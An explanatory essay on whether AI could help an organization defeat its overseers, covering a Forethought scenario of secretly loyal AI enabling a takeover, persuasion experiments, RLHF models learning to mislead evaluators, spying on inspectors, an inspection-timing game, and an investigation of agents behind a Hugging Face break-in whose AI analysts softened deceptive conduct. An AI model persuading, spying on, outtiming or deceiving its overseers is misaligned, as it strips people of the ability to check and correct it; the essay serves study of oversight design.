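In Forethought's extreme fictional scenario, Project Prometheus, the US government puts all frontier AI development under one director, who gradually replaces the researchers with AI that answers only to him. He then has this AI make every later system secretly loyal to him, including the drones and tanks the army deploys. When combat robots surround the White House on his orders, the violation is obvious to everyone, but military leaders can't call them off. Forethought thinks someone who seized power with AI could keep it indefinitely, because AI could replace the workers who might otherwise strike and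 even the allies who helped seize it.

This would require AI far beyond today's and an army that relied heavily on autonomous weapons. But it shows why waiting for an alarm would be a poor way to guard against a takeover. Overseers would have to examine the systems before the army deployed them and refuse permission if they couldn't rule out a secret loyalty. In the Prometheus scenario, outsiders test the systems but find nothing wrong because the project's AI is so far ahead of theirs.

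## Could AI persuade inspectors and parliamentarians?

Real inspectors and parliamentarians are easier to sway than the overseers in economic models of disclosure, who are assumed to be impossible to persuade. An organization under scrutiny has an obvious reason to try to persuade them.

Persuasion could defeat oversight even if the overseers had every fact they needed. Suppose the hypothetical panel discovers that the project has trained a forbidden model and tells the assembly. The project could admit it and argue that the rule didn't cover such a model, or that a suspension would only help a less careful rival. The members might then vote to do nothing, even though the project had disclosed its conduct and answered every question, as Bovens requires.

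### AI against debaters and canvassers

AI already outperforms some very good human persuaders, at least in text. The best evidence comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the University of Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, reports four preregistered experiments in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations.

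In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI persuaders were leading models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by providing information.

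The human persuaders had strong incentives. Except for the ordinary online workers, each group competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them were world champions, and they chose the proposals that everyone argued about. AI beat every group:

| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
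| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Another 8 hours with a coaching tool | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the proposals | 5.9 |

The coaching tool let debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have said in their place. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point after coaching, which could be chance. Compared only with the AI in their own experiment, they were 6.0 points behind before coaching and 4.1 points behind afterwards. The 4.6-point lead comes from an analysis that pools AI's results across experiments.

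Even the best human persuader moved listeners less than AI did, by an estimated 9.9 points compared with 13.9. Of the participants who started out against a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also change what people do. It compared AI with eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After a conversation with a canvasser or an AI, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by just under 7 pence and AI raised it by 21 pence.

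### Why AI won

AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held some of the AI persuaders to roughly the debaters' length and speed in the second experiment, those persuaders did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

The limits also cut the factual claims AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the average number of accurate ones explained 75 percent. These are correlations between group averages, and the experiment changed length and speed together, so it doesn't prove that making more claims made persuaders more effective. The researchers also can't tell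 why more claims would help. Each might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that persuades a particular listener, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

Participants were poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

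*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, found that training and prompting methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), the researcher David Rand suggests that a chatbot pushed to give more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing them. In the 2026 experiments, some models were far less accurate than the human persuaders, but others were more accurate, so this isn't inevitable.

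An organization that wanted to mislead its overseers could therefore put a few false statements among dozens of true ones, and the average reader probably wouldn't spot them.

### From online participants to overseers

The participants in these experiments were very different from inspectors. They had signed up for paid online studies, were talking to strangers, and had nothing to lose by being wrong. The conversations were all in text, so the results may not apply to a hearing where people can see and question each other. The software also stopped the human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, which may have slowed them more than real conditions would. Hackenburg and colleagues add that experienced negotiators or politicians might be more persuasive than the people they tested, as might anyone the listener already trusts.

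The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later. The researchers hadn't registered this follow-up in advance.

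Overseers have protections that the participants lacked. Their staff can look things up, they can take weeks over a decision, other parties will contradict the organization, and their job requires them to be suspicious. Knowledge also helped a little in these experiments, where AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. An experienced inspector might be even harder to sway, but if the project's AI outperformed human experts at research, the inspector would often be the less informed side.

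The fading of persuasion is less reassuring for overseers than for voters, because overseers make many of their decisions only once. Suppose 110 of the invented assembly's 200 members plan to vote to suspend a model. If 11 of them change their minds, the motion fails by 99 votes to 101. Those 11 are 10 percent of its supporters. AI persuaded 48 percent of the participants who began on the other side, though some of them might have shifted anyway. AI could therefore decide the vote even if members were more than four times as hard to persuade as the participants. If the members who switched regretted it at the next sitting, the model would already have kept running for three months.

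A vote is also an action, and AI that changes people's opinions doesn't necessarily change their actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could get people to act, including by signing real petitions and giving money. They found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behavior. All eight strategies aimed at behavior changed behavior more than the strategy that was best at changing attitudes. So the 48 percent figure, which measures opinions, could be too high or too low as a guide to votes.

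### What is known about officials

There is little evidence on real officials, and it is old. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* (2023), the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner describe a 2020 experiment in which they sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 US state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a language model far weaker than today's, wrote the rest. The emails argued for left-wing or right-wing positions on six issues, including gun control and taxes.

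Legislators answered the AI's emails almost as often as the students', with a gap of 2 percent overall. The rates were virtually identical on gun control and health. Some emails contained mistakes that revealed an AI had written them, such as one in which "Rebecca Johnson" called herself a single father.

A reply doesn't show that the legislator changed her mind, or even that she read the email herself. The experiment is better evidence that AI can imitate the public. Legislators care what voters think, so the project could influence the assembly by making members believe that their voters opposed a suspension. People have tried this with cruder tools. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on a proposed rule about internet providers, including millions that a single student had generated with a script. The fraud was easy to spot because only 6 percent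 of the comments were unique, but current AI could make every comment different.

Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators should rely less on their mail and more on polls and public meetings. That would help against fake voters, but not against an organization that openly made a very persuasive case.

A small study suggests that experts can prefer AI's arguments. In *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) asked five experienced debate coaches to rate arguments without knowing who had written them. The coaches gave the AI system's arguments an average of 4.3 out of 5 and the human arguments 3.7. But they compared only three arguments of each kind at a time, and they rated the arguments' quality, not whether they were convinced. The system also won 17 of 20 simulated debates against human-written cases, but an AI judged them.

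No published experiment appears to have tested whether current AI can change the mind of a legislator, auditor or inspector about a decision that is theirs to make. For now, estimates of how easily AI could persuade them must come from studies of other people.

### Training AI to win approval

AI might mislead overseers even if nobody in the organization wanted it to. Developers often train a model by asking people to rate its answers and then rewarding the kind they rate highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people can't tell a correct answer from one that merely looks correct, the training rewards both.

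In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training models on human feedback makes their mistakes harder for people to catch. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and earned more for judging correctly. The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes more convincing. On the passages, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent with one training method and from 47 to 70 percent with another. On the programs, it rose from 30 to 48 percent.

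The trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote but failed other tests. A project that trained its report-writing AI on which past reports had satisfied its oversight body could end up with the same kind of system.

Later work has weakened the result considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it had cut the passages so short during training that 86 to 88 percent of the questions had become unanswerable. The program that scored the answers wasn't given the passages either, so the model could only learn to sound right. When they fixed these problems and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, and they saw no sign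 that the model was exploiting the scoring program.

They repeated only one of the three setups, though, and didn't rerun the human evaluations. They also said they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of the effect on programming. A version of the critique titled *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* includes a reply from Wen's team, who said that shortening texts is common in training and that real supervisors often can't check long documents either.

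The corrected experiment suggests that a model tends to learn to answer truthfully when truthful answers win approval. That is reassuring for ordinary AI development and for an honest project, but less so for a project that has broken the rules, because it would lose the panel's approval if it reported accurately. Training would then reward whatever convinced the panel, much as it did when the passages were too short to answer from.

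People can get better at resisting an AI's false claims if they find out when it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that feedback made people's beliefs more accurate when an AI argued for false claims. It measured beliefs immediately after the conversation and didn't pay people for accuracy. Inspectors rarely get such feedback, since they may never learn which reassurances were false. They could get some by practicing on old cases with known outcomes, where an AI argues for the wrong side.

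### Is there a ceiling?

Some people doubt that AI can become much more persuasive, however capable it gets. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* reports two reasons from researchers who study persuasion: people will probably change their beliefs only so far, and the long, fact-filled conversations that work best are hard to arrange outside an experiment. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* treats alarm about AI and elections as another in a series of overreactions to new technology.

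An election experiment gives the sceptics some support. Rand told Scientific American that AI moved Americans' preferences between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump by only a couple of points on a 100-point scale. But that is still a large effect for politics. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the experiment, estimates that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

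AI was also much more persuasive when people's opinions were less fixed. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, the same researchers had AI argue for legalizing psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts, and support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points. Most of an inspection panel's decisions are closer to this than to a presidential election, because few parliamentarians have firm opinions on questions such as how many tests a new model should pass.

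The 2026 experiments offer a more specific argument for a ceiling on persuasion. AI held to human length did no better than the best humans, so its wording was apparently no more persuasive than theirs. If its advantage depends on the number of claims, returns diminish quickly. Roughly tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, added about 4 points. If tripling it again added another 4, AI would need about 111 claims to move people by 18 points. At the rate AI made claims in the experiment, that is nearly 6,000 words, or more than 20 minutes of reading. People can only read so fast, and they may stop paying attention well before the end.

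This is a rough extrapolation from models that existed in 2025 and early 2026, most of which were told to persuade with information. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that models differ in how persuasive they are and that changing their instructions had uneven effects. A superhumanly persuasive system might choose its 12 claims much better. Tailoring messages to the listener had only a small effect in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, but that study didn't give the AI years of a person's correspondence.

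The practical limits on persuasion also protect voters better than overseers, because a voter can close the chat window but an inspector has to listen to the organization she inspects, often for years. No study has measured how hundreds of conversations with the same AI would affect someone's judgment.

### Procedural defenses

If AI persuades mainly by saying a lot quickly, overseers can limit how much it says and how fast. The experiments suggest this would help, though the researchers weren't testing rules for hearings.

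The simplest rule would replace conversation with short written submissions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a fixed message, so switching to a fixed message would remove roughly a third of the effect. A strict length limit should reduce it further. But the AI that Hackenburg and colleagues held to human length still moved people by more than nine points, so a limit might still leave the project's AI about as persuasive as a champion debater.

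A length limit could also keep out evidence that the panel needs, so it should apply only to the project's arguments and not to the records the panel requests. The panel could also limit the number of factual claims and require the project to link each one to a record. Staff would have to check the claims before members saw them, because readers can't be relied on to notice errors. If each check took 30 minutes, 12 claims would take six hours and 37 would take more than 18.

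Waiting before a decision should help because persuasion fades. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after a month, so an assembly that heard the project's case and voted a month later would avoid more than half of it. The project would have to stay silent in between, or it could renew the effect. Delay is safe only if the risky activity can't go ahead in the meantime. It makes sense before the assembly grants permission to deploy a model, but an emergency suspension should take effect at once, with arguments heard afterward.

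None of these rules prevents a short, accurate and carefully checked submission from leaving out the most important fact. Opposing counsel, whose job would be to argue against the project, would have a reason to look for such omissions. The experiments tested only one-sided conversations, so they don't show how much of the persuasion a good reply would undo. Counsel would need the same time and word limits as the project, access to the project's records and enough expertise to use them. If both sides used AI, the overseers would be judging a debate between AIs.

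None of this would work if the project's AI could talk to members privately. It could tell a Dutch member that a suspension would cost Dutch jobs and a Japanese member that it would benefit the Dutch, and neither would know the AI had contradicted itself. For similar reasons, courts commonly restrict private contact between a judge and one side of a case. The panel could require the AI to communicate with members only in writing, on a record that all members and opposing counsel can read.

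The rule would also have to cover people who speak for the AI. AIhub describes a study in which an AI's arguments weakened belief in conspiracy theories even when participants thought the arguments came from a human expert. A project official could therefore present an AI-written case to a member over dinner, though only at human speed. Labeling the case as AI-written wouldn't solve the problem, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels didn't make messages less persuasive.

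Private influence could also come through everyday software. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* points out that an official who asks a chatbot to summarize a complicated policy lets the chatbot choose what to include and leave out. A member who used the project's model to summarize the panel's findings would be talking privately with the project's AI, perhaps without thinking of it that way.

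## Could the organization spy on its overseers or anticipate them?

An organization can mislead or avoid its overseers more easily if it knows what they think and plan to do next. Governments and spy agencies have already watched overseers in this way without advanced AI.

### The CIA and the Senate

In 2009 the CIA set up a computer network for the Senate Intelligence Committee's review of how the agency had detained and interrogated prisoners. PBS reports that Senate staff used CIA computers in a secure room to read through millions of pages of secret documents. They kept their own work on a separate drive on the same network.

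The committee found out that the CIA had looked at this work when the agency's director, John Brennan, told the committee's leaders in January 2014 that his staff had searched its computers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Dianne Feinstein Warns CIA Behavior Directly Challenges Constitution*.

According to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014), five CIA employees, two lawyers and three IT staff, improperly opened the drive used by the committee's majority staff or caused others to open it. Brennan ordered a halt, but the CIA's security office, unaware of his order, ran a keyword search on all of the majority staff's emails on the network and read some of them. The CIA also reported Senate staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes, based on inaccurate information. The department didn't open a criminal investigation of either side.

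Dilanian (2014) reported in *CIA director apologizes for Senate computer searches* that Brennan apologized and convened a board to consider discipline. A former senator chaired it, and three of its five members were senior CIA officers. According to the CIA (2015), the board recommended no discipline. It found that the five people under review had acted reasonably while investigating a suspected security breach, since there were no agreed rules for doing so. It called the opening of five Senate emails "clearly inappropriate" but a mistake, and it recommended written agreements on access to any future shared network. In the *Wyden Statement on CIA Accountability Board Report*, Ron Wyden, a member of the committee, called it "incredible" that no one had been held accountable.

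The committee was vulnerable to spying because it worked on the CIA's computers. Researchers from METR and Redwood also used OpenAI's devices. Whoever runs a computer can usually see what its users open and search for, so an assessor who uses a company's devices has to trust the company not to look.

### The head of the IAEA

The US government intercepted dozens of phone calls between Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, and Iranian diplomats, three unnamed US officials told the Washington Post (Linzer 2004, *IAEA Leader's Phone Tapped*). ElBaradei had questioned US intelligence on Iraq, and some officials were searching the transcripts for a reason to remove him. Officials who had read the transcripts said they contained no evidence of wrongdoing. An IAEA spokesman said the agency had "always assumed that this kind of thing goes on".

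According to Democracy Now!'s *El Baradei Will Run Unopposed* (2005), the story had damaged the US campaign against ElBaradei. But the US had failed to find a rival candidate before the story appeared, and Pomper attributes the campaign's troubles to that failure in *ElBaradei Unopposed for Third Term*. ElBaradei got his third term later in 2005.

The IAEA had little leverage over the US, which paid about a quarter of its budget. The panel overseeing a joint AI project could face the same problem if the government spying on the panel were the project's most powerful member, whose money and votes the panel needed.

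### A member of the European Parliament

In March 2022 the European Parliament set up a committee, PEGA, to investigate governments' use of Pegasus and similar spyware. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, takes over phones. Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek journalist on the committee, had tested his phone's security before he joined. He told CyberScoop that he hadn't expected anyone to hack a committee member, because "it would be a big scandal".

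Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that Pegasus had infected his phone at least twice, in October 2022 and March 2023 (Scott-Railton, Marczak and colleagues, *Espionage Against the European Parliament*, 2026). In October, committee members were exchanging drafts of their first report and planning a visit to Greece and Cyprus. In March, they were working on the final version. The attacker could have read confidential drafts and messages.

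Apple sent Kouloglou a warning four days before the second infection and two more afterwards, but he didn't remember seeing any of them. He learned about the hacking only after he asked the Citizen Lab to examine his phone in May 2026, three years after the committee adopted its report.

Scott-Railton and colleagues couldn't tell which government was responsible but found no sign that it was Greece. They linked the first infection to an operator that had also targeted exiled Russian and Belarusian journalists. There were no known consequences by July 2026, when TNW's *Pegasus hack of the EU’s own spyware investigator sparks calls* described the European Commission as silent. The Parliament told Reuters that it had been offering its members spyware screening since 2022, according to Telegraph India's *EU lawmaker who probed spyware became Pegasus target, researchers say*.

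In all three cases, the overseers learned about the spying from someone else, so there may well be many other cases that nobody has discovered. But these accounts don't show that spying softened the overseers' conclusions. The Senate committee published a long and very critical summary of its findings in December 2014, and PEGA condemned several governments.

### What AI would add

The more people who know about a spying operation, the more likely it is that one of them will expose it. The ElBaradei intercepts became public because officials who knew about them talked to a reporter. Suppose the invented project intercepted 100 messages a day from each of the panel's 30 inspectors and the assembly's 200 members, or 23,000 a day in total. An analyst who read one message a minute for eight hours would get through 480, so the project would need 48 analysts. If each had an independent 5 percent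 chance of reporting the operation, the chance that at least one did would be about 91 percent. The project's AI agents could read all the messages without involving those 48 people.

The organization could use AI to build a profile of each overseer, covering whom she trusts, what worries her and which arguments have changed her mind before. It could combine these profiles with records of past inspections to forecast what overseers would ask or where inspectors would go. Much of this material wouldn't require spying, because the organization would already have the overseers' requests for documents and, if inspectors used its computers, a record of every search.

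Some of this is based on things AI has already done, such as the intrusions at Hugging Face and Medicare. The value of profiles is less certain, since *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that tailoring messages to the listener made them only slightly more persuasive. Any estimate of how accurately AI could predict what a particular committee or inspector would do is conjecture.

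Forecasts can help oversight, because a director who knows which question is coming can prepare a full and honest answer. But the project could also use a forecast to schedule a violation for when nobody is looking.

### An inspection game

A simple game shows how much damage forecasts could do. Each day the project either obeys a rule or breaks it. If it breaks the rule, it gains 1 if the panel doesn't inspect that day and loses 9 if the panel does. If the panel inspects on a random share *p* of days, the project gains an average of (1 − *p*) − 9*p*, or 1 − 10*p*, per violation. This is zero when *p* is 10 percent, so inspecting on at least 10 percent of days makes violations unprofitable.

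Now suppose the project can forecast inspections with 90 percent accuracy. This means that it correctly predicts 90 percent of the days with an inspection and 90 percent of the days without one. (Overall accuracy would be a misleading measure. If the panel inspected on 10 percent of days, someone who always predicted "no inspection" would be right 90 percent of the time without knowing anything.)

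The project breaks the rule only on days when it expects no inspection. Over 1,000 days, it would do this well:

| Share of days inspected | Violations missed | Violations caught | Project's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 810 | 10 | 720 |
| 30% | 630 | 30 | 360 |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 0 |

The panel has to inspect at the rate where the project's gains and losses balance. The project gets away with a violation on 0.9(1 − *p*) of all days and is caught on 0.1*p* of them. Gains and losses balance when 0.9(1 − *p*) = 9 × 0.1*p*, which gives *p* = 0.5, so the panel has to inspect five times as often as before. If the forecasts were 99 percent accurate, it would have to inspect on about 92 percent of days.

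The panel could instead keep inspecting on 10 percent of days and ask for a larger penalty. The project would get away with 810 violations for every 10 that the panel caught, so the penalty for each one caught would have to be 81 times the gain from an undetected violation, instead of 9 times.

A cheaper solution is to choose the days at random. If the panel uses a random number generator and nobody else learns the result, even superhuman AI can do no better than assign each day a 10 percent chance of an inspection. Inspecting on 10 percent of days is then enough again.

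But the schedule has to stay secret until the inspectors arrive. A hotel booking, a request for a site pass, or spyware on one inspector's phone could reveal it. The panel should draw each day's result as late as possible and tell very few people. Advance notice would undo the benefit for any violation that the project could hide in time. A day's notice would be little help in hiding a building but would leave ample time to delete a file.

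Forecasts also help less with long violations. A forbidden training run that took 60 days and couldn't be paused or hidden would have only a 0.2 percent chance of avoiding an inspection. All of these figures hold only if inspectors recognize every violation they see. If they recognized only half, the panel would have to inspect twice as often even without forecasts.

### Slower ways to get around overseers

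An organization can also overwhelm its overseers with documents. Suppose the panel asks for evidence about one model and the project sends 6 million pages. Reading 500 pages a day each, the panel's 30 inspectors would need 400 working days to finish. The project would have answered the request in full, and its AI could easily write another 6 million pages that looked relevant. The panel could ask for an index and for specific documents, but it would have to know what to ask for.

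Delay works well if the organization can keep operating in the meantime. Suppose the project appeals against a suspension, and each appeal postpones the assembly's decision to its next quarterly sitting. Four appeals would then give the project a year. AI that outperformed human lawyers could probably find plausible grounds for all four. The simplest defense is a rule that a suspension stays in force during an appeal, so that the project loses by delaying.

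Governments can also wait for an inquiry to end. PEGA's members regularly complained that governments weren't cooperating, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament’s PEGA Committee of Inquiry calls on Member States*. In *Spyware*, the European Parliament's press release about the final report, the committee's rapporteur, Sophie in 't Veld, said, "Not one government has really been held accountable." The Parliament adopted the committee's recommendations by 411 votes to 97, but Agence Europe's *Spyware, MEPs call on Member States to regulate and justify use* notes that the text wasn't binding. Three years later, TNW reported that the recommendations had gone largely unanswered.

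The project could also act between sittings, without the assembly's permission. If it deployed a model the day after a sitting, hospitals and tax offices might depend on it by the next one. The assembly would then have to vote on whether to switch off something people used every day, which is much harder than refusing permission beforehand. The project could use forecasts of members' votes to judge when this was likely to work.

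Offers of jobs and other benefits are harder to forbid. An inspector who hopes to work for the project might go easier on it even if nobody has offered her anything. A parliamentarian might do the same if she wants its next data center in her district. Profiles of its overseers would help the project decide whom to approach, and in a close vote it would need to win over only the few members with the most to gain. Rules against taking such jobs for several years after leaving an oversight role would help, but they would also discourage some of the few qualified people from becoming inspectors.

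A powerful member could try to replace the overseer. Linzer describes how the US organized the removal in 2002 of José Bustani, the head of the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. He had tried to involve the organization in the search for chemical weapons in Iraq. The US sounded out other members, then forced a vote and narrowly won. The removal caused little diplomatic fallout, mostly because few people paid attention to the organization. An inspection panel that the public had never heard of would be vulnerable in the same way.

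### Exclusive access to strategy and hacking

All of these methods exist without AI. Forethought, writing about coups, argues that they could become much more powerful if a few people had exclusive access to the best AI. Its argument goes roughly as follows.

If AI research speeds itself up and one project pulls far ahead, that project could run millions of copies of AI that outperforms human experts at planning, persuasion and hacking. Its leaders could keep the best systems to themselves, on the grounds that this was safer or more productive, and use them to plan political campaigns and find weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. These advantages would compound, since the AI could advise the leaders on how to gain more control, and its skill in research and hacking could help them give other systems secret loyalties that nobody else could detect.

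Outmaneuvering a panel of 30 inspectors should be much easier than overthrowing a government, so the argument might apply to oversight sooner than to coups. The project could read the panel's messages, work out which inspector was close to finding something, and keep her busy elsewhere. The panel wouldn't have comparable AI to secure its own systems or notice the pattern.

A limited form of exclusive access may already exist. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says that under a recent executive order, parts of the US government will get new frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. An agency could then briefly have better AI than the legislators who oversee it. That could be long enough to prepare for a hearing, though it isn't a decisive advantage.

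The argument is a forecast about AI that doesn't exist. It is stronger for hacking than for strategy, because AI agents have already broken into real systems. A political plan depends on what many people decide, and even an excellent planner can't control all of them. Overseers can give hackers less to steal by discussing sensitive matters in person, with no devices in the room. That wouldn't protect the evidence, which would mostly be digital.

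### What would happen if the organization were caught?

An organization that spied on a parliament controlling its budget and legal mandate could lose both if it were caught. A loss that large could deter spying even if discovery were unlikely. In the inspection game, an organization that stood to lose 99 instead of 9 would be deterred by a 1 percent chance of that loss.

However, the parliament would have to discover the spying, trace it and then agree to punish it. Suppose it has a 50 percent chance of discovering the spying, a 40 percent chance of tracing anything it discovers, and a 40 percent chance of punishing anyone it identifies. The chance of punishment is then 8 percent, which is too low to deter an organization that would gain 1 from spying and lose 9 if punished.

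Accountability failed at different points in the three cases. Kouloglou's attacker stayed hidden for years and remains unidentified. The CIA admitted its search and apologized, but nobody was disciplined. The US was publicly accused of tapping ElBaradei's phone, but the IAEA depended on American money. Superhuman AI could make it harder to detect spying and identify who did it, by leaving fewer traces or planting evidence that pointed to someone else.

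More screening would raise the chance of discovery. Checks of parliamentarians' devices are optional at the European Parliament, and Scott-Railton and colleagues recommend much wider checking. PEGA had proposed an independent EU laboratory that could examine devices and investigate surveillance. An inspection panel would need something similar outside the project's control.

The threat of punishment would weaken as members came to depend on the project. If their hospitals and armies ran on its AI, cutting its budget would hurt them too, and some might fear that a rival country would overtake them. The project might also learn by spying that too few members would vote to punish it. If it had a decisive advantage, it could ignore a vote against it.

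## Does AI assistance let weaker overseers check a stronger system?

Oversight bodies can also use AI to read records, test claims or investigate. This AI-assisted oversight clearly lets them cover more material, but it is less clear that it helps them recognize a violation by a system more capable than they are.

### Tools for legislators and courts

Caputo argues that expertise makes government hard to hold to account, but he thinks AI could make agencies' decisions easier to examine. He proposes a database for the US Congress that contains major new regulations and the evidence behind each one. A legislator's staff could ask it questions in ordinary language, such as which alternatives the agency considered or how the agency interpreted a key term in the law. The tool could also learn what each member cares about and alert her to relevant rules, so she wouldn't have to wait for a complaint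 or a lawsuit to find out about them.

AI assistance could also show which assumptions a decision depends on. Suppose a rule costs $30 million now and prevents $100 million of damage in 30 years. That benefit is worth about $55 million today if the agency discounts the future by 2 percent a year, but only about $13 million at 7 percent, so the rule looks worthwhile at the lower rate and wasteful at the higher one. A legislator might never find the discount rate in a 200-page document, but she can form an opinion about it once she knows the conclusion depends on it.

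The hypothetical inspection panel could use a similar tool on the project's safety claims. The panel might find that the case for releasing a model depends on monitoring catching 99 percent of forbidden actions. If monitoring caught only 90 percent, ten times as many would get through, so the panel would know to ask how the project arrived at the 99 percent figure.

For courts, Caputo proposes that agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system they rely on to make rules or decide cases. Among other things, it would record:

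- what the system does, and whether a person reviews its output
- what data it uses
- how well it performed in tests, including deliberate attempts to make it fail
- how the agency monitors it and what has changed since it was introduced
- which officials are responsible for it

An agency that significantly changed how a system made decisions would have to update the dossier and announce the change. Independent auditors would check the system against the dossier. If it passed, a court would presume that the technical side of the agency's decision was reasonable, though a challenger could still win by showing a specific flaw. Judges would therefore rely on the audit instead of having to evaluate the AI themselves.

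The panel would mainly use a dossier to work out what to ask for. An inspector could request the test results for the model version that the project used on a particular day, or the name of whoever approved a change. But the project would write the dossier, which wouldn't list a secret loyalty, so the auditors would have to be good enough to find one themselves.

Caputo acknowledges that his tools have limits and that "none of this substitutes for congressional will." He notes that legislators may avoid oversight because it could hurt them politically or because they would rather blame the agency, so the invented assembly could have an excellent search tool and never use it.

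He also worries about automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it. He suggests recording how often each reviewer overrules the AI and how long she takes. A reviewer who never disagrees, or who approves cases faster than she could read them, probably isn't checking the AI's recommendations.

Finally, Caputo's proposal depends on audit costs rising more slowly than government complexity. Historically, the cost of overseeing government has risen at least as fast as its complexity. Caputo expects AI to break this pattern because checking work is generally cheaper than producing it, and because auditors can reuse a good test on many systems. He accepts that if audit costs keep pace with complexity, the dossier will be just another layer of paperwork.

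### Investigating 1,300 transcripts in six days

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how AI assistance works in practice when people use it to investigate other AI. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026, trying to establish how its agents had behaved. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

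Three people couldn't have read all 1,300 transcripts. If the average transcript had 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person would need 100 hours to read it. Three people reading eight hours a day with no days off would need almost 15 years to finish.

The researchers delegated much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents, many of which managed other agents, searched for patterns and picked out passages for the researchers to examine. Wijk and colleagues say that without AI, a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available.

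It used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that rate, investigating one transcript from each of the invented project's 30,000 agents would cost about $9 million, and doing so every week for a quarter would cost about $120 million. Routine monitoring wouldn't need to be as thorough, and AI may get cheaper, but these figures show why it matters whether Caputo is right about costs.

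The researchers rated the AI agents' judgment and reliability as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The researchers expect they missed other errors. They tried to spot-check the agents' work, but it included well over a thousand pages of written analysis, which was often hard to follow, and the most important findings often weren't highlighted.

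The agents analyzing the transcripts were also too sympathetic to the agents they were reading about, often adopting their point of view. In one case, an agent described a malicious action in innocuous terms, and the AI analyzing the transcript didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. When the researchers asked another AI to review the case, it wrote that the first analysis might have made the behavior sound too concerning, partly because other agents involved in the break-in had approved it. The researchers saw no evidence that either AI was understating the problem on purpose.

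The researchers couldn't rule out deliberate deception, though. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself involved in the break-in, accounting for about 5 percent of the agents. The researchers didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have.

To check their coverage, they chose 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this sample, they estimated that their transcripts included the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

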